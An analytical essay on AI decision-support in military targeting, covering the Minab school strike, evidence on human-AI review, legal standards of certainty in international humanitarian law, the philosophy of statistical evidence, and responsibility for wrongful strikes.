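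An army could measure how often its reviewers and its software get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes an audit for hospitals in which staff compare the clinician's and the model's errors on the same cases, using a reliable record of the right answers. Nobody has yet used it to measure this overlap in a working hospital. Armies would find the audit harder, because they often don't learn what a target really was. They could run it in exercises, but would have to repeat it after each software update.

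### Can the combination beat the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

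When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on two tasks. People classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

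If people's mistakes on the hotel reviews had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. Participants would then have had many chances to correct the AI, but they apparently couldn't tell when to. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

This implies that human checks may become less useful to armies as targeting software improves. However, most of these comparisons used a single measure of performance, such as accuracy. A reviewer who can only veto attacks may lower overall accuracy but still prevent some of the worst mistakes, as in the review of the same data. Vaccaro and colleagues say that, for this reason, it may be worth keeping people involved even where the AI is more accurate on average. The reviewer may also be better than the software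 at one part of the task, such as noticing children near a launcher.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the 2024 review by the same team, found much the same. Across 1,955 pooled comparisons, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. That loss is larger than in the 2024 review, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the problem has grown. Results also vary widely between studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

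Some combinations of a person and a machine do perform better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people, a language model, or both decided how much stock to order, always starting from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. With the language model's help, people did about 10 per cent better than the better of the two alone. But a person can adjust an order by a few boxes, whereas a reviewer can only accept or reject a flag, so she cannot use what she knows to make a small correction.

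There is little comparable evidence from military tasks. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a US Air Force exercise in which AI recommended targets and human judgement was "complementary" to its output, but gives no figures. Shabibi examined civilian harm in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. The comparison can't isolate Maven's effect, because the number of strikes that used it is secret and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

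### Measures that might improve the check

Seeing the machine's answer can make people's errors more like the machine's, so a reviewer could record her own judgement first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar measures by asking participants which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these three groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the process less.

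Everyone in the aircraft and drone experiments answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiments can't show whether answering first helped. To answer first in targeting, a reviewer would need to see each image without the software's yellow box, mixed in with images of places the software hadn't flagged. Otherwise she would know that every image in her queue was a suspected target. This takes time, but an army that kept the first answers could use them to measure how often its analysts and software make the same mistakes.

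Displaying the software's confidence seems less promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found that it did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. This result is an average over many kinds of task, so a well-calibrated confidence score might still help a particular crew.

Showing the age of the data could reveal a different problem, since software can give a high confidence score to an outdated record. If 1 per cent of military buildings change use each year, a commander who required 95 per cent certainty would have to order a new check after about five years. The screen should show the date of the evidence, not the date of the last approval. Staff had repeatedly reviewed the building in Minab, so a recent approval date would have made the old record look current.

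Of these measures, explanations have been tested most directly in the military. They made Israeli military personnel less averse to a machine's recommendations, but that doesn't show that the personnel rejected more of the wrong ones. In wider research, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations, and *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites research in which they didn't reliably help when the person and the AI were about equally accurate. An explanation can also increase misplaced trust if it repeats the error behind the recommendation, for instance by citing the outdated database entry for Minab.

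Training may help if it includes the machine's failures. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the relevant information before accepting its advice, though they still didn't check everything. The closest military evidence is the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians, which can't separate the effects of training and selection.

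Another way to keep reviewers alert is to plant errors for them to find. Airports do this with security staff, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for objects in cluttered images missed about 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Planting errors makes them more common, so reviewers have more reason to keep looking.

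Planted errors would also let an army measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. If it planted 50 wrong flags among the 1,000 and the reviewer rejected only ten, it would learn that she was catching about 20 per cent of errors, provided that the planted errors resembled the real ones. A bus labelled "launcher" would test whether she looks at the picture, but testing whether she checks the records would require a false database entry. The army would also have to remove every planted flag before a strike, since missing one could send a missile to a place chosen for a test. None of this evidence on rarity comes from military targeting.

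Planted flags don't help with targets that the software missed, so Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts regularly search some of the imagery without cues from the AI.

Giving the reviewer a separate source is the most direct way to provide the independent evidence in the example, and the measure most relevant to Minab. Public listings showed a school at the site. A separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes there, but its findings never reached the database, according to a CNN report cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The support for using a separate source comes more from such examples and from arithmetic than from military experiments.

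### What changed after Minab

American officials added more sources and more AI after the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that Palantir and the military have made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine if a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more intelligence from publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

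The software's role in the original error is still unclear. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. But the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October.

Using open-source intelligence and refreshing targets are the most promising changes, because they can add evidence that the old record lacked. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school, so that person should investigate the conflict rather than assume the map is right.

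Such warnings could be useful even if most were false. Suppose a list contains 10,000 buildings and 100 of them are no longer military. If the software flags 90 of these and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it produces 1,080 warnings, of which only one in 12 is right. Checking all the warnings at 20 minutes each would take reviewers 360 hours, compared with about 3,300 for the whole list. They would still miss ten converted buildings, and might miss more if they came to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a building was military.

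The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases on its own. There are good reasons for that limit, but it means a person has to make the correction. If a reviewer acts on Maven's warning but nobody updates the record, another headquarters could later choose the same building as a target from the same database.

### Is a second system a second opinion?

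Another AI system can review the intelligence in seconds, much faster than a human, but it adds an independent check only on errors whose source it doesn't share with the first system. Suppose that of the 100 wrong flags in the original example, 60 result from software misreading images and 40 from outdated records. A second system that uses the same records might catch 48 of the image errors but none of the errors from outdated records. If it also keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags, precision rises from 90 to about 94 per cent.

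A third system like it would raise the precision to about 95 per cent. Adding more after that wouldn't help, because each would reject some real launchers and leave the 40 outdated records on the list. If a comparison with public maps caught half of those records, it would remove 20 errors that extra systems would miss.

Even the figure for image errors may be too optimistic, because different AI models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the second system from another supplier wouldn't guarantee an independent check.

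A commander who doesn't know that their own evidence overlaps with the AI's may be worse off using both than using one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the two sources as independent when they overlap. Her expected error is the error that would remain if the sources were independent, plus an extra error that grows in proportion to the overlap. With enough overlap, the extra error outweighs the benefit of combining the sources, and she does worse than the AI alone.

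To avoid this, she has to know where each piece of evidence came from. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask about their sources. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. A second system could help by listing the sources behind a target and showing which of them depend on the same record, instead of only adding its own approval.

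While the military was adding AI reviews, it was losing people who could have checked targets separately. Zhang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. An assistant could help one person read far more reports than before. But if it draws on the same records as the targeting software, the remaining team member will need time to look for other evidence while doing the work of ten people.

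## How certain must an attacker be, and can a statistical prediction supply that certainty?

Reviewers can remove many but not all of the wrong flags from a list of targets, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. International humanitarian law governs that decision, but no treaty states the required certainty as a percentage. Philosophers have also questioned whether a probability based on statistics about other people, however high, is the right kind of reason to kill someone.

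### The duty to verify

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States and Israel haven't, but they accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones.

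Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, even when they already think it very probably is a military objective. A commander who is 97 per cent sure that a parked truck is a rocket launcher hasn't met this duty if she fires without checking when a drone overhead could confirm it within five minutes at no risk. A lieutenant who is under rocket fire and has no drone may have done everything feasible when he is only 85 per cent sure. The ICRC similarly considers that a commander who relies solely on one software system's output to decide whether something is a military objective is unlikely to meet her obligations, because the law calls for an assessment of information from all available sources.

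How much checking is feasible also depends on how many people are available to do it. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) Inspector General (2026) found that the department had lost or reassigned many of the people who worked on reducing civilian harm and might not be complying with its own policy on the subject. An army with fewer analysts can truthfully say that less checking was feasible, so if the duty covered only what the staff on shift could do, a government could weaken it by cutting the budget.

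### The rule on doubt

Under Article 50, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used for military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, point out in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023) that the rule on objects doesn't cover means of transport. On their reading, the truck by the grain store would not be presumed civilian, although its driver would get the benefit of any doubt about whether he was a civilian.

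Both rules apply only if somebody has a doubt, so they don't help when everyone involved is confident but wrong. The commanders who attacked the school in Minab had a record listing it as part of a naval facility and may have felt no doubt. The duty to verify was more useful there because it required them to look for information that might have raised doubt. A report can also hide doubt by stating a machine's prediction as fact, as happened with the Chinese ship.

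Courts judge an attacker by what it was reasonable to believe at the time. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the information available, that the person is a combatant. An attack on a civilian can therefore be lawful if the attacker reasonably mistook the civilian for a combatant. An attacker who had no reason to think the target was a combatant has arguably broken the rule, even if the target turns out to be one.

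### How much doubt is too much?

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, discusses several of the phrases that armies and experts use in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023):

| Where the wording comes from | The standard |
|---|---|
| British military manual | "Substantial doubt" bars an attack |
| American rules of engagement card in Iraq | "Reasonable certainty" |
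| American counter-terrorism strikes | "Near certainty" |
| Harvard manual on air and missile warfare | Doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back |

None of these gives a number, and one officer might take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70 per cent while another takes it to mean 95. Schmitt thinks any single threshold oversimplifies. In his view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law allows. Under Norway's military manual, attackers similarly weigh the doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

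The threshold from earlier, W / (W + M), shows how such a sliding scale could work. If killing the wrong man is 19 times as bad as letting an ordinary fighter go, an attacker must be 95 per cent sure. If the target may be a senior commander whose escape would be five times as bad as an ordinary fighter's, the threshold falls to 19 / 24, or about 79 per cent. Schmitt adds that attackers should discount the target's value if they aren't sure the attack will achieve its purpose. If the commander's death would have only a 40 per cent chance of disrupting his group, his value falls from 5 to 2 and the threshold rises to about 90 per cent.

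Under the formula, a civilian who resembles a commander has less protection than one who resembles a private, though neither has done anything wrong. Neither the formula nor Schmitt sets a minimum probability, although Schmitt's test of what a reasonable attacker would do might imply one.

The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose books include *Law and Morality at War* (2017), rejects this kind of balancing. He argues that soldiers may intentionally kill someone only if they reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, and that a greater military advantage can't make up for lacking that belief. A soldier who thinks a man is 30 per cent likely to be a commander doesn't believe that he is one, so on Haque's view she must not fire, however great the military advantage of killing a commander.

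The philosopher Seth Lazar also sees problems with a fixed threshold. A threshold of 95 per cent certainty would forbid an attack at 94 per cent but treat attacks at 96 and 99.9 per cent alike, although the attack at 96 per cent is 40 times as likely to kill the wrong person. In a 2018 paper on uncertainty and the ethics of killing, Lazar argued that moral theories that forbid violating people's rights should use decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. This approach can still give heavy weight to a person's right not to be killed. But somebody has to choose the weight, and a commander under pressure could choose one that permits the attack she already wants to make.

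### The American position

From 2015, the American military's Law of War Manual said that the law does not presume anyone to be a civilian. It argued that such a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023, stating that commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

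Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, called the presumption a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but noted that the manual doesn't necessarily reflect the views of the whole government. The updated manual allows commanders to attack despite some doubt if they decide in good faith on the information available and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

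The 2023 version still appears to be in force, since the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025, published in 2026, refers readers to it. In that report, the department uses a standard close to a percentage to count civilian casualties, recording those it finds "more likely than not" resulted from an American operation, but it has no equivalent figure for deciding whether to attack.

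Some lawyers thought the reversal was a mistake. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that it could endanger civilians and soldiers alike. Nasu and Watts object that the manual goes further than the treaty because it requires soldiers to start from the presumption even when they have no doubt. They ask whether a soldier who hasn't yet overcome the presumption may aim a weapon or measure the range.

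The presumption of civilian status may make less difference than either side expects. A military lawyer complains in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that the manual gives no precise standard for overcoming it, and Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, finds the changes confusing to implement. The lack of a standard matters a great deal for software, because a flag is information indicating that a man is a fighter even if only 28 per cent of such flags are right. An officer could claim that the flag overcame the presumption, and a critic would have to argue that acting on it was unreasonable or that the officer had failed to verify it.

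States also disagree about what an attacker must be certain of. Many armed groups have no uniforms or membership lists, so armies infer who belongs from what people do. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, members of such groups are targetable only if their continuing role is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view. Suppose 95 per cent of the men that software flags as members of a group are members, but only 60 per cent of those members have a continuing fighting role. A flagged man is then only 57 per cent likely to be targetable under the Red Cross guidance.

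### The prisoners and the blue bus

A standard of reasonable belief leaves open whether a statistic can make a belief reasonable. Legal scholars have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using invented trials. In a version of a puzzle by Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard. One prisoner refuses to join in, but a film of the attack is too blurred to show which one. A prosecutor picks a prisoner at random and charges him with murder. The prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict him.

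In another puzzle, a bus injures a woman at night. She didn't see its colour, but the Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the buses in town. Most people think this isn't enough to make the company pay. In a second version, half of the town's buses are blue, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time testifies that the bus was blue. The probability is again 80 per cent, but many people think the company should pay. The psychologist Gary Wells found a similar pattern in experiments in 1992. Even when people thought two cases equally probable, they were much less willing to rule against the company on a bare statistic.

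Applied to targeting, the argument runs:

1. A high probability that comes only from the patterns of a group can justify a bet that a particular man is a fighter, but not a belief that he is one.
2. An attacker may deliberately kill a man only if she is justified in believing that he is a fighter.
3. A targeting score is a probability that comes only from the patterns of a group.
4. Therefore, a score alone can't justify killing him.

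A lottery shows why betting on something might differ from believing it. Someone who holds one of a million tickets would be sensible to bet that hers will lose. But she doesn't know that it will, and it would seem odd for her to call it a loser and tear it up before the draw.

The requirement of belief has legal support, since the test in the Galić judgment is whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant. Lazar's approach doesn't require belief, because it works directly with probabilities.

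The yard puzzle also applies imperfectly to war. If an army knows that a camp holds 99 fighters and one civilian, the law may allow it to bomb the camp, because the civilian's death can count as incidental harm to be weighed against the military advantage. A court, by contrast, can't punish 100 prisoners on the grounds that only one is innocent. The puzzle is more relevant when a soldier aims at one man and has to decide who he is.

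The United States has made such decisions from a "pattern of life", a record of someone's movements, contacts and habits. In signature strikes in Pakistan and elsewhere, it attacked people because they behaved like militants, without knowing their names. But a pattern of life can include very different kinds of evidence. It might show that a man carries mortar shells to a firing position every night, or only that he is of fighting age, lives in a hostile village and often travels in a convoy.

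### What might be wrong with a bare statistic

In 1986 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that evidence about an individual must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact in question. The witness remembers a blue bus because one passed her, but the accident did not cause the company's 80 per cent share of the market. By this test, footage of a man carrying mortar shells is good evidence that he is a fighter, because being a fighter is why he is carrying them. His age and village are not good evidence, because they would be the same if he had never become a fighter.

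Thomson's test separates the two kinds of pattern well, but it is hard to apply to the data that targeting software uses. A man may have called a known fighter because he was planning an ambush or because the fighter is his brother. The call record looks the same either way, so an analyst would have to know why he called to say whether it passes the test. The test also needs adjusting for predictions, because next week's attack can't have caused today's evidence, though a plan to attack could cause both.

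In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, called sensitivity. They ask whether the evidence would still have led to the same conclusion if it had been false. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have run 80 per cent of the town's buses.

An operator needs to know whether the software would still have flagged this man if he weren't a fighter. She can't learn this from its overall false-alarm rate. In the province of 100,000 people, the original software wrongly flagged 4,900 of the 98,000 non-fighters, or 5 per cent. Suppose 5,000 of these non-fighters are close relatives of fighters, and the software flags 4,000 of them because they share houses and phones with them. It then flags only 900 of the other 93,000. A non-fighter's chance of being flagged is therefore 80 per cent if he is a close relative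 of a fighter and about 1 per cent if he isn't.

Evidence can mislead even careful observers when it is insensitive to the fact they are checking. In January 2015, an American drone struck an al-Qaeda compound near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan and killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The government said that it had watched the site for hundreds of hours and had no reason to believe that either man was there. The observers were right that the compound belonged to al-Qaeda, but captors keep hostages out of sight, so the footage would have looked much the same with or without hostages inside.

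Enoch and his colleagues use incentives to explain why a court should care about sensitivity. If courts convicted people on group statistics, a person would have less reason to obey the law, since staying out of the crime wouldn't protect him. The same holds in war. If an army attacks men because of their age, village and relatives, a man who refuses to fight is no safer than his brother who joined, so he has less reason to stay out.

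A third explanation, moral encroachment, is that whether a belief is justified depends partly on how morally bad it would be to be wrong. On this view, the same evidence could justify the analyst in believing that a man is a fighter when she is choosing whom to watch, but not when she is choosing whom to kill. A threshold set by how bad each error would be, by contrast, affects what she may do about her belief but not whether the belief is justified.

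This view fits the common practice of asking for more evidence as the stakes rise. But on its own it requires only a higher probability, so a statistic of 99.99 per cent might still be enough. Sarah Moss, who defends a version of it, adds that people are sometimes morally required to take seriously the possibility that someone is an exception to the statistics. In the yard, that would mean seriously considering that this prisoner might be the one who refused.

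The stakes are high whichever mistake an officer makes. A man near a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb, so mistakenly believing that he is harmless could also kill people. The officer might then be justified in believing neither that he is a fighter nor that he is a civilian. Article 50 sensibly requires her to consider him a civilian, which she can do without believing that he is one.

### The case for the better predictor

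Many philosophers and lawyers think the puzzles prove much less than they seem to. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence about individuals also depends on generalisations. The court trusts the witness who saw a blue bus because people with good eyesight usually get colours right in that kind of light. Her 80 per cent reliability is a statistic, just like the bus company's market share.

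In war, refusing to use the more accurate predictor can also lead to more deaths. Suppose informants who claim to have seen a man carrying weapons are right 80 per cent of the time, while software that uses only statistical patterns is right 95 per cent of the time. Of 100 people attacked on an informant's word, 20 would be the wrong people, compared with five for the software. An army that insisted on eyewitnesses would have evidence about each individual, but it would kill 15 more people by mistake for every 100 attacked.

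This is a good reply to anyone who would rule out statistical evidence altogether, but a weaker defence of attacking on a score alone, because armies can often use both an informant and software. If the two make unrelated mistakes, their agreement is stronger evidence than either provides alone. The comparison of averages also leaves out who the victims are. The software's five mistakes might nearly all be fighters' relatives, who would then face a far higher risk than their neighbours for something they can't change. An informant can be unfair too, for instance by naming a man he owes money to.

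The defenders of individual evidence seem right that accuracy on average isn't enough, and their critics seem right that statistics should still be used. An operator needs to know how often the software is wrong about people like the man in front of her, but there is more than one way to decide who is like him.

### One man in two groups

Suppose 1,000 men in a province call known fighters every week, and 600 of them are fighters themselves. The province also has 500 male teachers, of whom five are fighters. A drone team is watching a teacher who calls a known fighter every week. He seems 60 per cent likely to be a fighter if judged as a regular caller, but only 1 per cent likely if judged as a teacher.

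Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which the English logician John Venn described in 1866. Everyone belongs to many groups, and the share of fighters differs between them, so 60 per cent and 1 per cent are both correctly calculated. Two programs could both be perfectly calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same man, if one used only phone records and the other only occupations.

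The obvious solution is to look at men who belong to both groups. If 20 teachers call fighters every week, at most five of them are fighters, because only five of all the teachers are. The chance that a man picked from these 20 is a fighter is therefore between zero and 25 per cent. The two original figures can't narrow that range, but they show that 60 per cent was far too high.

Narrowing the group helps only up to a point. Investigators might establish that two of the 20 are fighters, which gives 10 per cent, but with so few men a single mistake would change the figure by half. If they add that this man is 34, has a cousin who is a fighter and lives beside the river, he may be the only person left in the group. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group for which there are reliable data. People can disagree about which group that is, and an attacker who wants to fire has a reason to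 prefer the one with the highest rate of fighters.

In software, the comparison group depends on the features that its developers and training data give it. If it has no information about occupations, it will give the teacher the same score as a mechanic with the same phone records. In *Deciding with AI Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy describes software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian because its training data included few people who move as he does. Its score may be reliable for most people who walk unusually while carrying something long, but a person who recognises the object as a crutch can use a much better comparison group.

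### When to defer to a predictor that nobody can explain

An operator often can't find out how the software produced its score. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems that a particular user can't understand, though other people could in principle, from systems that nobody fully understands, including their developers. Large machine-learning models are usually opaque in both ways. Opacity alone doesn't make it irrational to believe their outputs. People trusted thermometers before they had a good theory of heat, because the readings matched what they could check in other ways.

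The operator needs the software to have a good record in recent tests, under conditions like hers and on the same kind of prediction. It must also be more accurate than she is, particularly in cases where they disagree. If all this is true and she knows nothing relevant that the software didn't use, she should believe its prediction over her own impression.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes between trusting someone because they have more information and trusting them because they are better at interpreting it. Targeting software may have both advantages, since it can search a million phone records and find patterns in them that no analyst would. But if the operator has seen something that isn't in the software's data, she should ask what it would predict with that information included. To do so, she has to know what data went into the prediction. A list of the software's inputs and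 their dates may therefore help her more than an explanation of how it combined them.

Even a rational belief may not make the attack lawful, because Article 57 still requires any further check that is feasible.

New evidence can defeat an operator's reason for deferring to a prediction by counting directly against it. Suppose well-tested software flags a man, and the flag means he is 95 per cent likely to be a fighter, or odds of 19 to 1. A factory's records then show that he was at work during three ambushes attributed to his supposed unit. If such records are 40 times as likely for a non-fighter as for a fighter, the odds become 19 to 40, and the chance that he is a fighter falls to 32 per cent. The operator can make this adjustment only if the software hadn't already used the factory's records, because otherwise she would be counting them twice.

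Other evidence makes the score less reliable without indicating whether the man is a fighter. If the score rests entirely on a phone's history and he bought the phone second-hand last week, the history belongs to someone else. The probability that he is a fighter then returns to about the base rate, which is 2 per cent in the original province. Snow on the ground, a new version of the model or a report that the enemy is using decoys would also make the score less reliable, though usually by less.

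Operators can be too quick to treat a case as an exception to a prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that reliably predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in 1989 that people who are free to overrule such formulas find too many exceptions, and usually do worse than if they had always followed the formula.

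An operator needs more evidence to overrule targeting software by attacking than by holding fire. If she holds fire on a flagged man because he walks oddly, she may let a fighter go, but she can often keep watching him. If she wants to attack a man whom reliable software has examined and not flagged, she needs enough evidence to outweigh its prediction as well as any doubt about his status, so a hunch that he looks like a fighter is far from enough.

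## Who is responsible when the prediction is wrong?

An operator can follow every rule about evidence and still kill the wrong person. Whether anyone is to blame depends on how people made the decision as well as on its outcome.

### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Suppose two officers each fire at a truck. The careful one is 97 per cent sure it is a rocket launcher, based on drone footage and an intercepted call, and could not feasibly check anything more. The truck is carrying grain, and its driver dies. The careless one fires on a flag without checking it, although flags of that kind are right 28 per cent of the time, and destroys a real launcher. The careful officer made the better decision, even though it had the worse outcome.

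An army that investigates only its failures will miss many bad decisions. If officers order 1,000 strikes with 97 per cent certainty and 100 on unchecked flags, about 30 of the careful strikes and 72 of the careless ones will hit the wrong target. Investigators who examine only those 102 strikes will miss the 28 careless ones that succeeded, and the officers who ordered them may be praised for acting quickly.

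In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called a related puzzle "moral luck". People blame a reckless driver who kills a child more than an equally reckless driver who meets nobody on the road, and philosophers still disagree about whether that is fair. But the outcome clearly affects what an army owes. Even if the careful officer deserves no punishment, the truck driver's family may still deserve an explanation and compensation.

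### What each kind of responsibility requires

People who ask who was responsible for a strike may have quite different things in mind:

| | Who may bear it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral blame** | Anyone involved | A wrong act or omission, with enough control and knowledge to have done better |
| **Criminal guilt** | An individual | A prohibited act, the state of mind that the offence specifies, and proof beyond reasonable doubt |
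| **Command responsibility** | A commander | A crime by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| **State responsibility** | A government | A breach of international law by its forces or by others acting for it |
| **Product liability** | A manufacturer or seller | A defect or missing warning that caused the harm |

Command responsibility concerns crimes that other people commit, and is separate from a commander's guilt for her own orders. It doesn't apply when an analyst makes an innocent mistake, because the analyst has committed no crime, and software can't commit one. A commander who relies on a wrong flag may still be guilty, but only for what she did herself.

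The response to the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how separate these kinds of responsibility can be. No member of the Vincennes's crew faced a court martial. Some of the victims' families sued the American government and companies that helped build the Aegis system, but an appeals court dismissed their case in 1992. It held that in wartime nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs authorised force. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability.

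American law protects a military contractor from lawsuits over defects if its equipment met detailed specifications that the government had approved and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. A company that sells targeting software to the Pentagon therefore has much less reason to fear such a lawsuit than a company that sells car brakes.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed, a situation they call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. The core of the argument is:

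1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has control over, or can foresee, the errors of a system that learns.
3. Therefore, nobody is to blame for the harm that these errors cause.

Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have tried to surrender. Its programmers couldn't predict what it would learn to do, its commander's orders didn't determine its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded armies shouldn't use such weapons.

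The argument needs an answer even for decision-support systems, where a person approves each attack and the software never fires anything. That person may have no way of knowing that a particular flag is wrong, and then she has control in name only.

Its first premise is too strict if it requires control and foresight at the moment of the harm. People blame a drunk driver for having driven at all, even if he could not brake in time. They also blame a doctor for not foreseeing an allergic reaction if she never opened the patient's file. The premise should require only that someone could have acted differently earlier, when the danger was foreseeable.

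The second premise is plausible only for individual errors. Anyone who has read the test results can predict that the software will flag some people wrongly, even though no engineer can predict that it will flag a particular teacher. If a commander approves 300 flags that are each independently 99 per cent likely to be right, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is wrong. Commanders also decide whether to use the software and how long their staff spend on each flag, and they can often set the threshold.

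Commanders can be to blame for taking a known risk. According to +972's reporting on Gaza, they knew that about one in ten flags was wrong, so they could foresee thousands of errors without knowing who would be wrongly flagged. Knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone blameworthy, since a surgeon also knows that some of her patients will die. Blame also depends on whether the benefit justified the risk and whether the commander could reasonably have reduced it.

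This reply is weaker when nobody had reason to know the true error rate. Suppose engineers test software honestly and find that 1 per cent of its flags are wrong. Then the enemy starts using a new kind of decoy, and by the next morning 30 per cent are wrong. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the first few mistakes. But the same could happen if an informant with a perfect record told his first lie, and few people would say that informants create a special gap in responsibility.

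Software can replace people who would have been at fault, and this does seem new. Software that fails to check a map for schools isn't careless, as an analyst would be, because it has no duties. An army that replaces ten analysts with software therefore has ten fewer people to blame for the same error. This creates a real gap in responsibility, which the army can close by giving somebody the duty of ensuring that the software's output is checked against the map.

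### Sharing the blame

Responsibility can also be hard to assign because many people each contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Suppose five people are each supposed to check a target, and each check has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching an error. If all five check, an error gets through about 3 per cent of the time. If one skips the check, this rises to about 6 per cent, so each person can think that skipping hardly matters, but if all five skip it for that reason, every error gets through.

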